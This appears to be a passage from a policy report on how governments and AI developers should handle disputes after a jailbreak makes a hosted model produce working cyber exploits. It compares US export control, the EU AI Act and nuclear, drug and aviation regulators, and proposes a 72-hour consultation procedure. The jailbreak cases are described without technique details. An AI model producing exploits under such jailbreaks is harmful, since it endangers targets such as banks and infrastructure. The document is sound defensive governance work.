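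A company can appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives anyone "directly and adversely affected" 45 days to file. The Under Secretary may grant or refuse an informal hearing, but must decide "within a reasonable time" and explain the decision in writing. This is the first time in the process that the rules clearly require reasons. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it, and the decision on the appeal is final.

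In June, that official was Kessler, who had joined some of the calls and would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. He could have passed the appeal to another official in the bureau, but not to anyone independent of it.

Courts also have little power to review export-control decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which most federal agencies have to follow, a judge can strike down a decision that the agency has not adequately explained. But section 4821 in title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from that act's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. Licensing decisions were also exempt under the previous export statute, and ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described them as "final and unreviewable". An appendix to a National Academies report argued that courts could safely review more of these decisions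 if they kept to non-political questions, but Congress kept the exemption when it passed the 2018 law.

Courts can still hear some claims. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the exemption in the previous statute did not stop judges from hearing constitutional claims, or claims that officials had exceeded the powers Congress gave them. A court could therefore have considered whether a chatbot's answer is an export. It would probably never have reached the question the engineers were arguing about, whether Amazon's technique made Fable 5 dangerous, because that question concerns neither the Constitution nor the limits of officials' powers. If it had, the government could have shown its classified evidence to the judge alone, and Anthropic could not have answered it.

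NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The California company makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to cancel the directive, and said it would seek a preliminary order against enforcement. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court with little of practical value to decide. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

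Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In the supply-chain case, the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's security concerns, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That case involved a different statute, but it gives developers little reason to expect quick relief from the courts.

### The executive order and the unpublished framework

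Ten days before the June letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order sets up a way for the government to examine powerful models early but gives officials no new power to stop a release.

The order requires several agencies to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The public part of the definition is therefore effectively "a model that the NSA designates". The definition concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its biological capabilities would not qualify.

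The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the public launch may be later. Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

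That sentence covers only section 3, so it protects developers less than it seems to. The order also leaves existing legal powers untouched, including export control. A company could complete the voluntary process and still receive an export-control letter the day after launch. The company could not sue for breach of the order, because section 5(c) creates no enforceable rights. The order does not address what happens when a developer disputes a designation, or when testers and the developer interpret the same result differently.

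The framework that the White House finished in August might have filled that gap. Officials planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House would not disclose who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It does not seem to have been published since, so the public does not know whether it contains a procedure for disputes.

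Companies inside the process may know more. Secrecy about the tests is easier to defend than secrecy about who contacts whom in a dispute, because a published threshold would help a developer train a model to stay just below it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards while government agencies keep the final say.

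On 29 September, six technology companies signed a further voluntary arrangement with the administration, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors could produce evidence useful in a dispute, but the reported commitments all concern how the companies supervise themselves, and none obliges the government to consult them before it acts.

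### The European procedure

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the work of applying those powers. The act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. If a panel of independent scientists suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert.

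The act lets the AI Office open a structured dialogue with the developer before the Commission requests information or access to the model, or asks the developer to change or withdraw it. At the access stage, the dialogue covers the developer's internal testing and safeguards, which is close to what engineers from both sides would need to discuss in an access dispute. The dialogue is always optional for the Commission, and the act sets no time limit for it.

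Article 91 then lets the Commission demand documents and other information. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface, or request the source code.

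Under Article 93 the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

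A developer can also settle by offering, during the dialogue, to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic's promise in June of a better classifier would have suited this procedure. In Washington, the company made its promises in a blog post and an exchange of letters and got no formal assurance that the matter was closed.

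The duty to hear the developer comes from Article 94, which applies the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and give the company at least ten working days to be heard. If urgency makes this impossible, they can act first, but they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. A company can also ask the EU's courts to annul a binding decision, but this does not automatically suspend the decision.

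The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and made its first requests that month. The act requires it to adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work, how it picks independent experts, and what procedural safeguards apply before it can impose a fine.

This would have worked less well in June than it might seem. Had the Commission given Anthropic notice on Friday 12 June, the minimum period would have run until Friday 26 June. Officials as worried as those in Washington would probably have thought that too long to leave online a model they believed was dangerous, so they would have declared the case urgent and acted at once. But they would then have owed Anthropic their exact grounds and a prompt hearing. The law would also have given them an easy reason to talk to Anthropic's engineers on the first day.

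### Proposals for a power to block releases

The American AI Security Act would replace voluntary testing with a compulsory review. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

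If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. This puts the burden of delay on the government, whereas under export control the model stays offline however long officials take. But an overworked agency might run out of time on a dangerous model, or might protect itself by issuing cautious recommendations on day 29 without finishing its tests.

The bill targets planned releases, so it would do less for a dispute like the one over Fable 5, where the alarm came after launch. It could even delay a fix, because developers would need a new review before deploying a model after "substantial modifications". If a new safety classifier counted as one, a fix that took days to build could wait weeks for approval. Commerce could prevent this by exempting urgent safety fixes in the regulations it would write under the bill. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity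 and security clearances to replace the NSA. That is a good argument for involving the agency, but it does not show that the agency should work without an outside check.

In an essay published days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that present unacceptable risks (quoted in Rozenshtein). He wanted the judgement of risk to be based on third-party assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On 30 November he again called for a power to block releases under a defined process.

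Amodei took this position before the government used a blocking power against him, so his objection in June was more consistent than his critics allowed, even if a sceptic might think that a large company likes rules its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Amodei accepted that officials might need to stop a release, but objected to how they did it. Rozenshtein, who is outside the company, has a similar view: if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

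### Whether governments should have to consult first

The best argument for a duty to consult is that the developer has information the official needs. Its engineers can often say within hours whether a technique works on the current version, whether older models do the same thing, and how long a fix would take. A duty would also force officials to state their concern specifically enough for someone to test it. Consultation matters more under American export law than elsewhere because a company has little chance of correcting a mistake later. If judges will not examine the technical evidence and an official who helped make the decision hears the appeal, the hours before the order may be the only time when the evidence can change it.

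The main argument against requiring consultation is delay. If a jailbreak gives attackers a working weapon, a right to ten working days of discussion would let the company keep selling a dangerous product for two weeks. Officials may hold intelligence that they cannot share, and a company could use the consultation to lobby the White House or prepare a lawsuit. Advance warning is a particular concern in export control, because a chipmaker warned of a coming restriction can rush its stock abroad before the rule takes effect.

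That last concern is much weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off at any time. Customers might rush to use the model if they heard about the dispute, but confidential talks would largely prevent this. For an open-weight model, the concern is serious before release and irrelevant afterwards. Protecting secret intelligence is a real problem but often a limited one, because officials can usually describe what a technique makes a model do without revealing how they learned of it.

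Most of the argument is therefore about time. Ten working days is too long to wait when the problem is a jailbreak, and giving no notice is hard to justify when the developer can respond within an hour. A duty to consult for, say, 24 hours would do little harm in most cases. Even that would sometimes be too long, so the law would need an emergency exception like the one in the EU rules.

Under such an exception, the official who wants to skip the consultation also decides whether there is an emergency. Officials in June would surely have said there was one, and they may have believed it. To limit the damage from a wrong decision, an emergency order could lapse after a few days unless the government had given its reasons and heard the company by then. Officials could still act on Friday night with incomplete evidence, as they did in June, but to keep the model offline they would have to examine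 that evidence with the developer's engineers early the following week.

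## How nuclear, drug and aviation regulators consult before a shutdown

A 24-hour consultation is much shorter than the EU's ten working days, but some safety regulators move even faster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, sometimes decides within about an hour of a formal request whether a reactor may keep running. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to try to settle its concerns about a drug trial with the company before stopping it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft overnight, but then lets anyone affected propose another way to make the aircraft safe.

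### A reactor that asks to keep running

A nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If a listed pump or generator fails, the operators have a fixed time to repair it. If they don't finish in time, they must shut the reactor down, even if they need only a few more hours.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards steady operation and complete shutdown as a reactor's two safest states, and moving between them adds some risk. Its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) therefore allows the agency to agree not to enforce a specification for a short time if a shutdown would bring no safety benefit. The plant must seek a licence amendment instead if there is time for one, and it can't use the procedure for a problem it could reasonably have avoided.

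The process starts with informal calls. The procedure gives a duty phone number for the risk analyst at headquarters, and an operations centre can reach other staff after hours. If the formal call is likely to fall at night, the plant should brief the NRC during the day and send a draft of its request. The formal call is held on a recorded line where possible and normally includes risk analysts from the region and headquarters, and the NRC inspector stationed at the plant. The head of the NRC's regional office, or a delegate, decides after the licensing office at headquarters agrees.

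The plant bears the burden of proof. It has to name the requirement it would break, explain what went wrong and whether the same fault could affect other equipment, and give a timetable for the repair. It also has to describe the precautions it will take in the meantime and confirm that its own safety reviewers have approved the request. Finally, it has to show that running on would add very little risk, which it can do with a calculation:

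added risk = (yearly risk with the equipment out − normal yearly risk) × length of the extension in years

The NRC's guideline limits the added probability of reactor core damage to 5 in 10 million, and that of a large early release of radioactivity to 5 in 100 million. A plant may argue its case in words instead of numbers, and the limits are not pass-or-fail tests. NRC analysts make their own assessment, and the inspector checks the plant's claims against records and equipment as far as time allows. The specification stays in force throughout, so the plant must shut down if the repair time runs out before the NRC decides.

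The NRC gives its answer by phone. If it agrees, it states exactly which requirement it will not enforce and for how long. If it refuses, it has to say which criteria the plant failed to meet. The plant then has two working days to put its request in writing, and the NRC has another two to reply with a letter, which it publishes. The NRC can withdraw its permission at any time. Extensions are short, with special justification needed above 72 hours according to one part of the procedure and above five days according to another.

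The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) records how this worked at a plant in New Jersey. On Friday 31 January 2025, one of the plant's four emergency diesel generators, generator A, was out for planned maintenance when generator D developed a fault in its oil system at 7:35am. The operators had two hours to restore one of them and, failing that, another twelve to reach what the licence calls hot shutdown, so the deadline was 9:35pm. Around noon, the NRC heard that the operators might ask for more time. The formal call began at 8:30pm, after the operators had started to reduce power, and at 9:15pm the NRC gave them 28 more hours. Staff restored generator A at 9:21pm, so they never used the extension.

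Hope Creek's operator calculated that 28 extra hours would add a 3 in 10 million chance of core damage and a 3.7 in 100 million chance of a large early release. Both risks grow in proportion to time, so the plant would have reached the guideline limit for a release after about 38 hours and the limit for core damage after about 47. To reduce the risk, the operator promised to suspend welding and similar work, keep repair crews on site around the clock, and avoid maintenance that might affect the two remaining generators.

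The plant's operators were still investigating generator D when the NRC gave its permission in January. Three weeks later they found water in the oil system of one of the diesel generators, and the NRC (2025) opened a special inspection because the January problem had recurred. The recurrence suggests that regulators should keep investigating the cause of a problem after they have made a quick decision. It does not show that the permission was a mistake, because the permission depended on the repair of generator A.

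At the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, a call with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began at midnight. At 1:05am the NRC agreed to allow 36 more hours to repair a water pump, after its own analysts had reached results consistent with the plant's. According to the NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Wolf Creek Generating Station* (2024), staff then found an unrelated fault in the same water system and shut the reactor down that morning. The permission covered only the fault that the two sides had discussed.

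Plant operators use the procedure regularly but not often. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 15 notices from 2021 to 2025 and marks only two requests since 2000 as denied. The few denials don't necessarily mean the agency is lenient, because an operator that expects a refusal can drop the idea after the informal calls, and such cases would not appear on the list.

### A drug trial that the regulator wants to stop

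In the reactor cases, the company asks for relief from a rule it is about to break. An access dispute usually starts with an official who suspects a danger, which is closer to the FDA's procedure for drug trials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a clinical hold as an FDA order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one. The FDA can impose a hold if a trial exposes participants to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It can also impose one if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks, so a company gains nothing by withholding data.

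When the FDA finds a problem that might justify a hold, paragraph (c) of the regulation requires it to try to discuss and resolve the matter with the company first, unless patients face "immediate and serious risk". The regulation sets no minimum length for these talks. Until the agency issues a hold, its staff's comments to the company are only advice, and the trial can continue unchanged.

If the talks fail, the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug can order the hold by telephone. The order must identify the trials it covers and briefly explain why. The FDA must send a full written explanation as soon as possible, and within 30 days. The company can then send a "complete response" that addresses every issue in the order. Congress requires the FDA to answer in writing within 30 calendar days, as the agency explained in a 1998 rule. The trials stay on hold until the FDA tells the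 company they may resume, even if the agency misses its deadline.

The FDA can also impose a partial hold, which might stop one trial of a drug but let another continue, or forbid a high dose but allow a lower one. Patients in a suspended trial normally have to stop taking the drug, but the FDA can let them stay on it for their own safety. A company that still disagrees can ask for reconsideration, and in a scientific dispute it can suggest that the FDA invite outside experts.

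These deadlines are far too long for a dispute over a jailbreak. If the FDA took 30 days to explain a hold and 30 more to answer the company's response, the trial would be stopped for at least 60 days, more than three times as long as the June export controls lasted. The useful part of the procedure is its order. The FDA has to talk to the company before imposing a hold, unless the danger is immediate, and then has to give reasons specific enough for the company to answer.

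### An aircraft type that the regulator grounds

Aviation regulators often learn of a defect from the company that designed the aircraft. FAA rules require the designer to report certain failures within 24 hours of establishing that they happened. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying them. It normally proposes the directive first and invites public comment. In an emergency it skips that step and sends the directive straight to owners and operators, who must obey as soon as they receive it.

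The directive describes the danger, the aircraft affected, the work required and the time allowed, and names the FAA office responsible. Anyone may then propose a different way to deal with the danger, or a different deadline, under section 39.19 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, if the result is an "acceptable level of safety". An airline sends its proposal to the FAA inspector who oversees it. The inspector, who may add comments, passes the proposal to the manager of the office named in the directive. The airline can use its own method only after that manager approves it, and the rule sets no deadline for an answer. Unless the directive forbids it, an airline can usually fly an aircraft to a place where mechanics can do the work.

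On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded about 171 aircraft until their operators had inspected them. Boeing drafted inspection instructions and revised them after comments, and the FAA reviewed data from inspections of 40 aircraft before approving the final method on 24 January. The approval came 18 days after the order, which is as long as the June export controls lasted. Even experienced regulators can be slow, but the airlines knew from the start which part of the aircraft was the problem.

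The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash of October 2018 shows the risk of partial measures. Nine days after the crash, an emergency directive gave airlines three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual of the Boeing 737 MAX, but the aircraft kept flying. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. A congressional investigation concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the agency. Regulators therefore need other sources of evidence, even when their main source is the company that knows the product best.

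### What the procedures have in common

| | NRC enforcement discretion | FDA clinical hold | FAA emergency directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Head of the regional office or a delegate, with headquarters' agreement | Director of the division reviewing the drug | FAA issues the directive; the manager it names rules on alternatives |
| Who has to show what? | The plant shows that running on adds very little risk | FDA identifies a problem, then the company corrects it | FAA finds an unsafe condition, then the operator shows that its alternative is safe enough |
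| How fast? | Before the repair time runs out | By phone; reasons and replies within 30 days each | Directive binds on receipt; no deadline for alternatives |
| What if the regulator has not answered? | The plant shuts down | The trial stays on hold | The directive applies as written |
| What partial outcomes exist? | A short extension with extra precautions | A hold on one trial or part of one | Inspection, repair, new operating instructions, flight to a repair base |

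In each procedure, the company knows which official can give approval, and the decision is later recorded in writing even if it began with a phone call. Only the NRC is consistently fast, probably because it has to decide before a fixed shutdown deadline.

When a regulator misses a deadline, the company usually bears the consequences. This is a reasonable default when a mistake could kill people and the company knows more about the product than anyone else. But it gives officials little reason to hurry, as Anthropic found in June after its models went offline.

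### How far the comparison holds for AI

Nuclear, drug and aviation regulators have the legal power to demand information from companies, which need the regulators' permission to operate. A plant that misled its inspectors would put its licence at risk. American export-control law gives officials the power to stop a model but doesn't provide an inspector who is already familiar with it.

The regulators can also draw on long records of how equipment fails. Hope Creek could calculate how long it might safely run with two generators out because engineers have counted such failures for decades. Nobody can yet calculate how long Fable 5 could stay online with a known jailbreak before the chance of a serious attack passed some limit. Unlike a diesel generator's failure rate, that chance would depend on who learned of the technique and what they tried to do with it, and attackers do learn from published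 weaknesses.

For the same reason, an AI regulator could not simply copy the NRC's practice of publishing its letter within days. Both sides could still record the evidence and reasons immediately, then publish them after the developer has fixed the problem.

A working jailbreak can reach thousands of strangers in an hour, whereas a reactor stays in one place and a drug trial has a known list of patients. But the developer of a hosted model can patch or withdraw it for every user at once, while airlines had to inspect their grounded Boeings one at a time. This makes a short consultation less risky, though a patch or withdrawal can't undo any harm that attackers have already done.

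A nuclear regulator also knows what protection to expect when a plant promises a fire watch. A new safety classifier, however, has no operating record, and attackers will start looking for a way around it on the first day. Officials who accept a new classifier as a condition for keeping a model online should therefore treat it as a trial and retest it soon.

Scholars have mostly compared AI with drug approval rather than with emergency decisions of this kind. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that approval rules would fit the most advanced models badly if governments applied them in a simple way. The product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain and may spread, and many companies share the work of building and deploying a model. They expect better testing methods to ease some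 of these problems.

Their objections are weaker against a consultation over a single technique. The government and the developer can identify the exact model version and prompts involved, so they don't need a general definition of the product. They also need to estimate only how much harm the technique adds, not all the harm the model might do. As at Wolf Creek, however, the answer would cover only the problem they had examined, and a jailbreak found the next day would require another decision.

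The FDA's division of the burden of proof seems the fairest model for AI. The NRC can put the whole burden on a plant because the plant is about to break a specific rule it accepted in its licence. AI developers have no comparable rule for jailbreaks. A government should therefore first have to describe the problem in enough detail for engineers to reproduce it. The developer should then have to show that the problem is minor or that a fix works. The 737 MAX shows that independent testers need to check the developer's evidence.

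Most of the NRC's other practices would also carry over, including the duty phone, the list of questions the company must answer, the permission that expires on a fixed date and the written record within two working days. Its speed would be harder to copy. The NRC handled Hope Creek's formal request in only 45 minutes, but it had known since noon that one might come, the plant had a risk model ready, and at least 13 NRC staff joined the call. When a report of a new jailbreak arrives on a Thursday night, the much smaller CAISI may have to start from nothing.

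## How a rapid consultation would run, from first report to decision

The government and the developers have to agree on most of the procedure before any report arrives, so that CAISI does not have to start from nothing. No government has publicly adopted such a procedure in full. The closest published design is *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, which CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, released in 2026 while Fable 5 was still offline. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process for new jailbreaks. The two agencies would receive each report, reproduce the technique and its variants, test them on other companies' models, judge the severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public.

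The proposal sets no deadlines and gives the developer no defined part in handling a particular report. With deadlines and a developer role added, the process has seven steps. A report arrives, someone confirms receipt, both sides agree on what it claims, testers reproduce the finding, an official chooses an interim measure, someone records the decision, and the parties set a date to review it. Some steps will overlap, because a developer can take a precaution while the testers are still working.

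### From the report to an agreed claim

The first step is for whoever found the jailbreak to report it, and they need an address that someone monitors at night. A useful report gives the model version, the exact prompts, the model's full answers, the number of attempts and the names of everyone else who has the technique. In June, senior officials heard a summary of Amazon's finding by phone before they had the written report.

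A reasonable compromise is to send reports to the developer first and require it to pass serious ones to the government within an hour or so. If only the developer received them, it might withhold a finding that threatens its sales. Sending every report to the government as well would overwhelm a small testing centre with minor ones, and each extra copy of a working technique is another chance of a leak. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), could set the threshold for passing reports on, perhaps at level 3. Because the developer would be grading a flaw in its own product, a finder who thinks the grade is too low should be free to go straight to CAISI.

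A duty engineer at the developer and a duty officer at CAISI then each confirm receipt by replying with the time, a case number and the name of a person to call. These replies set the start time for the consultation and establish that both sides are reading the same document. If a shared case file had listed every report, Anthropic would have seen in June that Amazon was not the only company calling officials.

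Next, engineers from both sides write down the claim in one or two sentences that a test could prove wrong. They might write that a given prompt makes the current version produce a working exploit for a certain type of flaw in at least three of ten attempts, and that no older public model does so. They don't have to agree that the claim is true. If they can't agree on the wording, they can record and test both wordings. The NSA's reported opinion in June was too vague to test this way.

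The government should also say at this stage whether it has any other reason to restrict the model. Officials may not be able to share intelligence such as June's reported suspicions about China, but they can usually say that a second concern exists and that the jailbreak test won't resolve it.

### From reproduction to a review date

Government testers and the developer's engineers now run the technique in parallel. The testers need the original prompts, an account that the developer's automatic misuse systems won't ban halfway through, and access to other models for comparison. The developer should also keep a copy of the safeguards as they stood when the report arrived. Otherwise, if it patches the classifier on Friday morning, CAISI may test the technique that afternoon and wrongly conclude that it never worked.

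Some of this can happen within hours. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to look. Repeating a documented technique should normally be quicker. Finding out how far a technique extends takes longer. CNAS also reports that UK AISI needed only hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges, but days to extend it to long, multi-step tasks. An official who decides after one day will therefore usually know whether the technique works and roughly what it yields, but not what a determined attacker could do with it in a week.

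The official with legal authority over the model then chooses an interim measure, ranging from closer monitoring to full suspension. To inform that choice, the developer has to say which restrictions it can apply that night, how long each would take and which users each would affect. Without that list, the official can only suspend the model or do nothing. The developer also has good reason to act before anyone orders it to. If it can make a classifier stricter within an hour, it can do so while the testers work, and relax it if the finding turns out to be minor.

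A company might fear that a temporary restriction would look like an admission of wrongdoing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A consultation channel could apply the same rule to temporary restrictions.

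The official's staff record the decision in a page or two, covering the claim, the test results, the measure, the reasons and any disagreement. The developer can add comments before both sides sign. People tend to skip this step in a crisis. Minutes of the 12 June calls would probably have settled what officials asked Anthropic to do before they issued the order.

Finally, the record should include a review date and the name of the person responsible for the review. Lutnick's June letter set no such date. An interim measure should lapse unless an official renews it. An overworked office could miss the date and let a dangerous model return by accident, so the system could alert a more senior official a day before the measure lapses.

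### Who has to be on the call

The developer should send an engineer who can change the safeguards and a manager who can approve the change. A head of government relations can listen in, but can't tell the group whether a classifier update will be ready by morning. CAISI should send the people running the tests, so nobody has to relay the results. The person who found the jailbreak should join at the start to explain how it works, then leave before the discussion turns to confidential safeguards or intelligence.

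The official who can restrict the model should be on the call when the testers report. For an export-control order, that means someone at the Commerce Department with authority to sign or withhold the letter. If the official hears the testers directly, "this worked in four of ten attempts on one kind of flaw" is less likely to become "they broke it" as others relay it. But engineers may start to argue like advocates if the official listens to everything they say, so they could do most of the work among themselves and have the official join at fixed times.

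If a cloud company also serves the model, one of its engineers needs to be on the call. The developer may patch its own service while the cloud company's customers continue to use the old safeguards. The host has to confirm which version it is running, preserve its logs and block accounts if necessary. Many cloud companies already have incident teams, but their procedures are for conventional attacks. Robert Saul manages customer incident response at Amazon's cloud business. In an abstract published by NIST (2026), the federal standards institute to which CAISI belongs, he argues that every phase of the usual response needs rethinking when the target is a model. A company that both found the jailbreak and hosts the model, like Amazon in June, should send different people for the two roles.

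Each person needs at least one deputy with the same written authority. In June, officials were waiting for Amodei when Anthropic offered other senior people, and they may not have known what those people could promise. A written delegation might let Anthropic's duty manager tighten a classifier or switch off a feature for 24 hours without asking anyone. CAISI's duty officer could accept such a measure for the government but not order a suspension.

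Office hours cover about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a report that arrives at a random time has about a three-in-four chance of falling outside them. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time staff (168 ÷ 40), or about five or six allowing for holidays and illness, which is a lot for an organisation as small as CAISI. A rota of people on call at home would be cheaper, and serious reports should be rare enough for it to work.

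If a duty contact hasn't replied after 30 minutes, the caller should try the deputy, and after an hour, the head of the team. How a dispute is escalated should depend on what it is about. If the engineers disagree about a result, they should repeat the test with another tester present. If they agree on the result but their superiors disagree about how much risk to accept, more testing won't help, and the question should go to the Commerce official and the developer's chief executive.

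Both sides would also have to practise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise of this type in 2024, described in SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Officials and companies worked through a simulated attack involving an AI system and looked for ways to share information. An exercise about a disputed jailbreak could be just as short, and would reveal problems such as an outdated phone number or a deputy with no real authority.

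### An illustrative 72-hour timetable

Suppose a security firm finds a prompt that seems to make a hosted model write working exploits, and reports it at 9pm on a Thursday. The case and its deadlines are invented.

| Time since the report | Illustrative step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (Thursday, 9pm) | Sends the prompts, answers and model version | Security firm |
| 30 minutes | Confirm receipt and open a shared case file | Duty staff at the developer and CAISI |
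| 2 hours | Agree on a testable claim; save logs and a copy of the safeguards | Engineers from both sides |
| 3 hours | Make the classifier stricter for the affected requests | Developer and cloud host |
| 12 hours (Friday, 9am) | Report the first test results and comparisons with other models | CAISI and developer |
| 24 hours (Friday, 9pm) | Hears both sides, chooses an interim measure and gives written reasons | Commerce official |
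| 24 to 60 hours | Build a patch and look for variants of the technique | Developer and CAISI |
| 60 hours (Sunday, 9am) | Reports whether the patch holds, if it is ready | CAISI |
| 72 hours (Sunday, 9pm) | Ends, changes or renews the measure and sets a date for a new test | Commerce official |

The 72-hour limit applies only to the decision. Training a new classifier can take longer, so an official might well reach Sunday evening without a finished patch. The official could then renew a narrow restriction for another week, based on test results that both sides have seen.

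This schedule leaves a possibly dangerous model online for 24 hours before the official decides. The stricter classifier at hour three reduces that risk, although it may not block every variant of the technique. If the developer refuses to take any precaution, the official should hold the decision call that night.

When attackers are already using the technique, access has to be restricted before the technical discussion starts. Suppose an hour after the report, the developer finds in its logs that several accounts have used the same prompt to write exploits against a real bank. The developer should immediately block those accounts and switch off the affected function, or the whole model if it can't isolate the function. The cloud host does the same, and CAISI warns the bank through the appropriate agency. If the developer refuses, the official can order the restriction at once. The two sides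 then start their technical discussion, the official gives reasons within 24 hours, and the restriction lapses after 72 hours unless somebody renews it.

This branch should require evidence that someone other than an authorised tester has used the technique against a real target, so that officials don't invoke the branch whenever they are worried. The official should describe that evidence in the case file. A prediction that attackers will soon learn the technique would not be enough.

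Anthropic has promised something similar for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. The company says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". Waiting for confirmation may be too slow during a real attack on a power grid. A developer can quickly reverse a temporary restriction, so it should apply one on credible evidence and confirm the severity afterwards. The evidence will often come from the developer's own monitoring, so the system depends on a company promptly giving the government information that could get its product taken offline.

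### Where these ideas come from

Researchers and governments had described many of these steps years before the June dispute. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* listed explicitly optional practices for AI companies, including a public process for receiving reports of jailbreaks and arrangements for passing those reports to the authorities. It also warned that sharing a weakness can alert attackers as well as potential victims, and that publishing it may not be justified if nobody can fix it soon.

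*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argued that developers should prepare to restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The options ranged from limiting particular users or features to shutting the model down, and the paper said companies should also plan how to recover afterward. These preparations are similar to what a developer would do as its part of a consultation channel.

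*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work and tell other developers, who would pause similar work until someone had analysed the danger and adequate precautions were in place. This suits a jailbreak that works on many companies' models, because attackers would move to another model if only one were suspended, but it is poorly suited to a narrow jailbreak of one model. The paper also notes that an agreement between competitors to stop work may breach competition law.

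Work in 2025 paid more attention to how reports are passed on. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who report them in good faith, and better ways to pass a report to every company it might affect. The same year, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security lead preparations for AI emergencies. It suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could be a point of contact for national security agencies, and that a body such as CAISI could receive sensitive reports and pass them on. An industry association could help distribute a warning, but in a dispute over one company's model, it would also put competitors between that company and the government.

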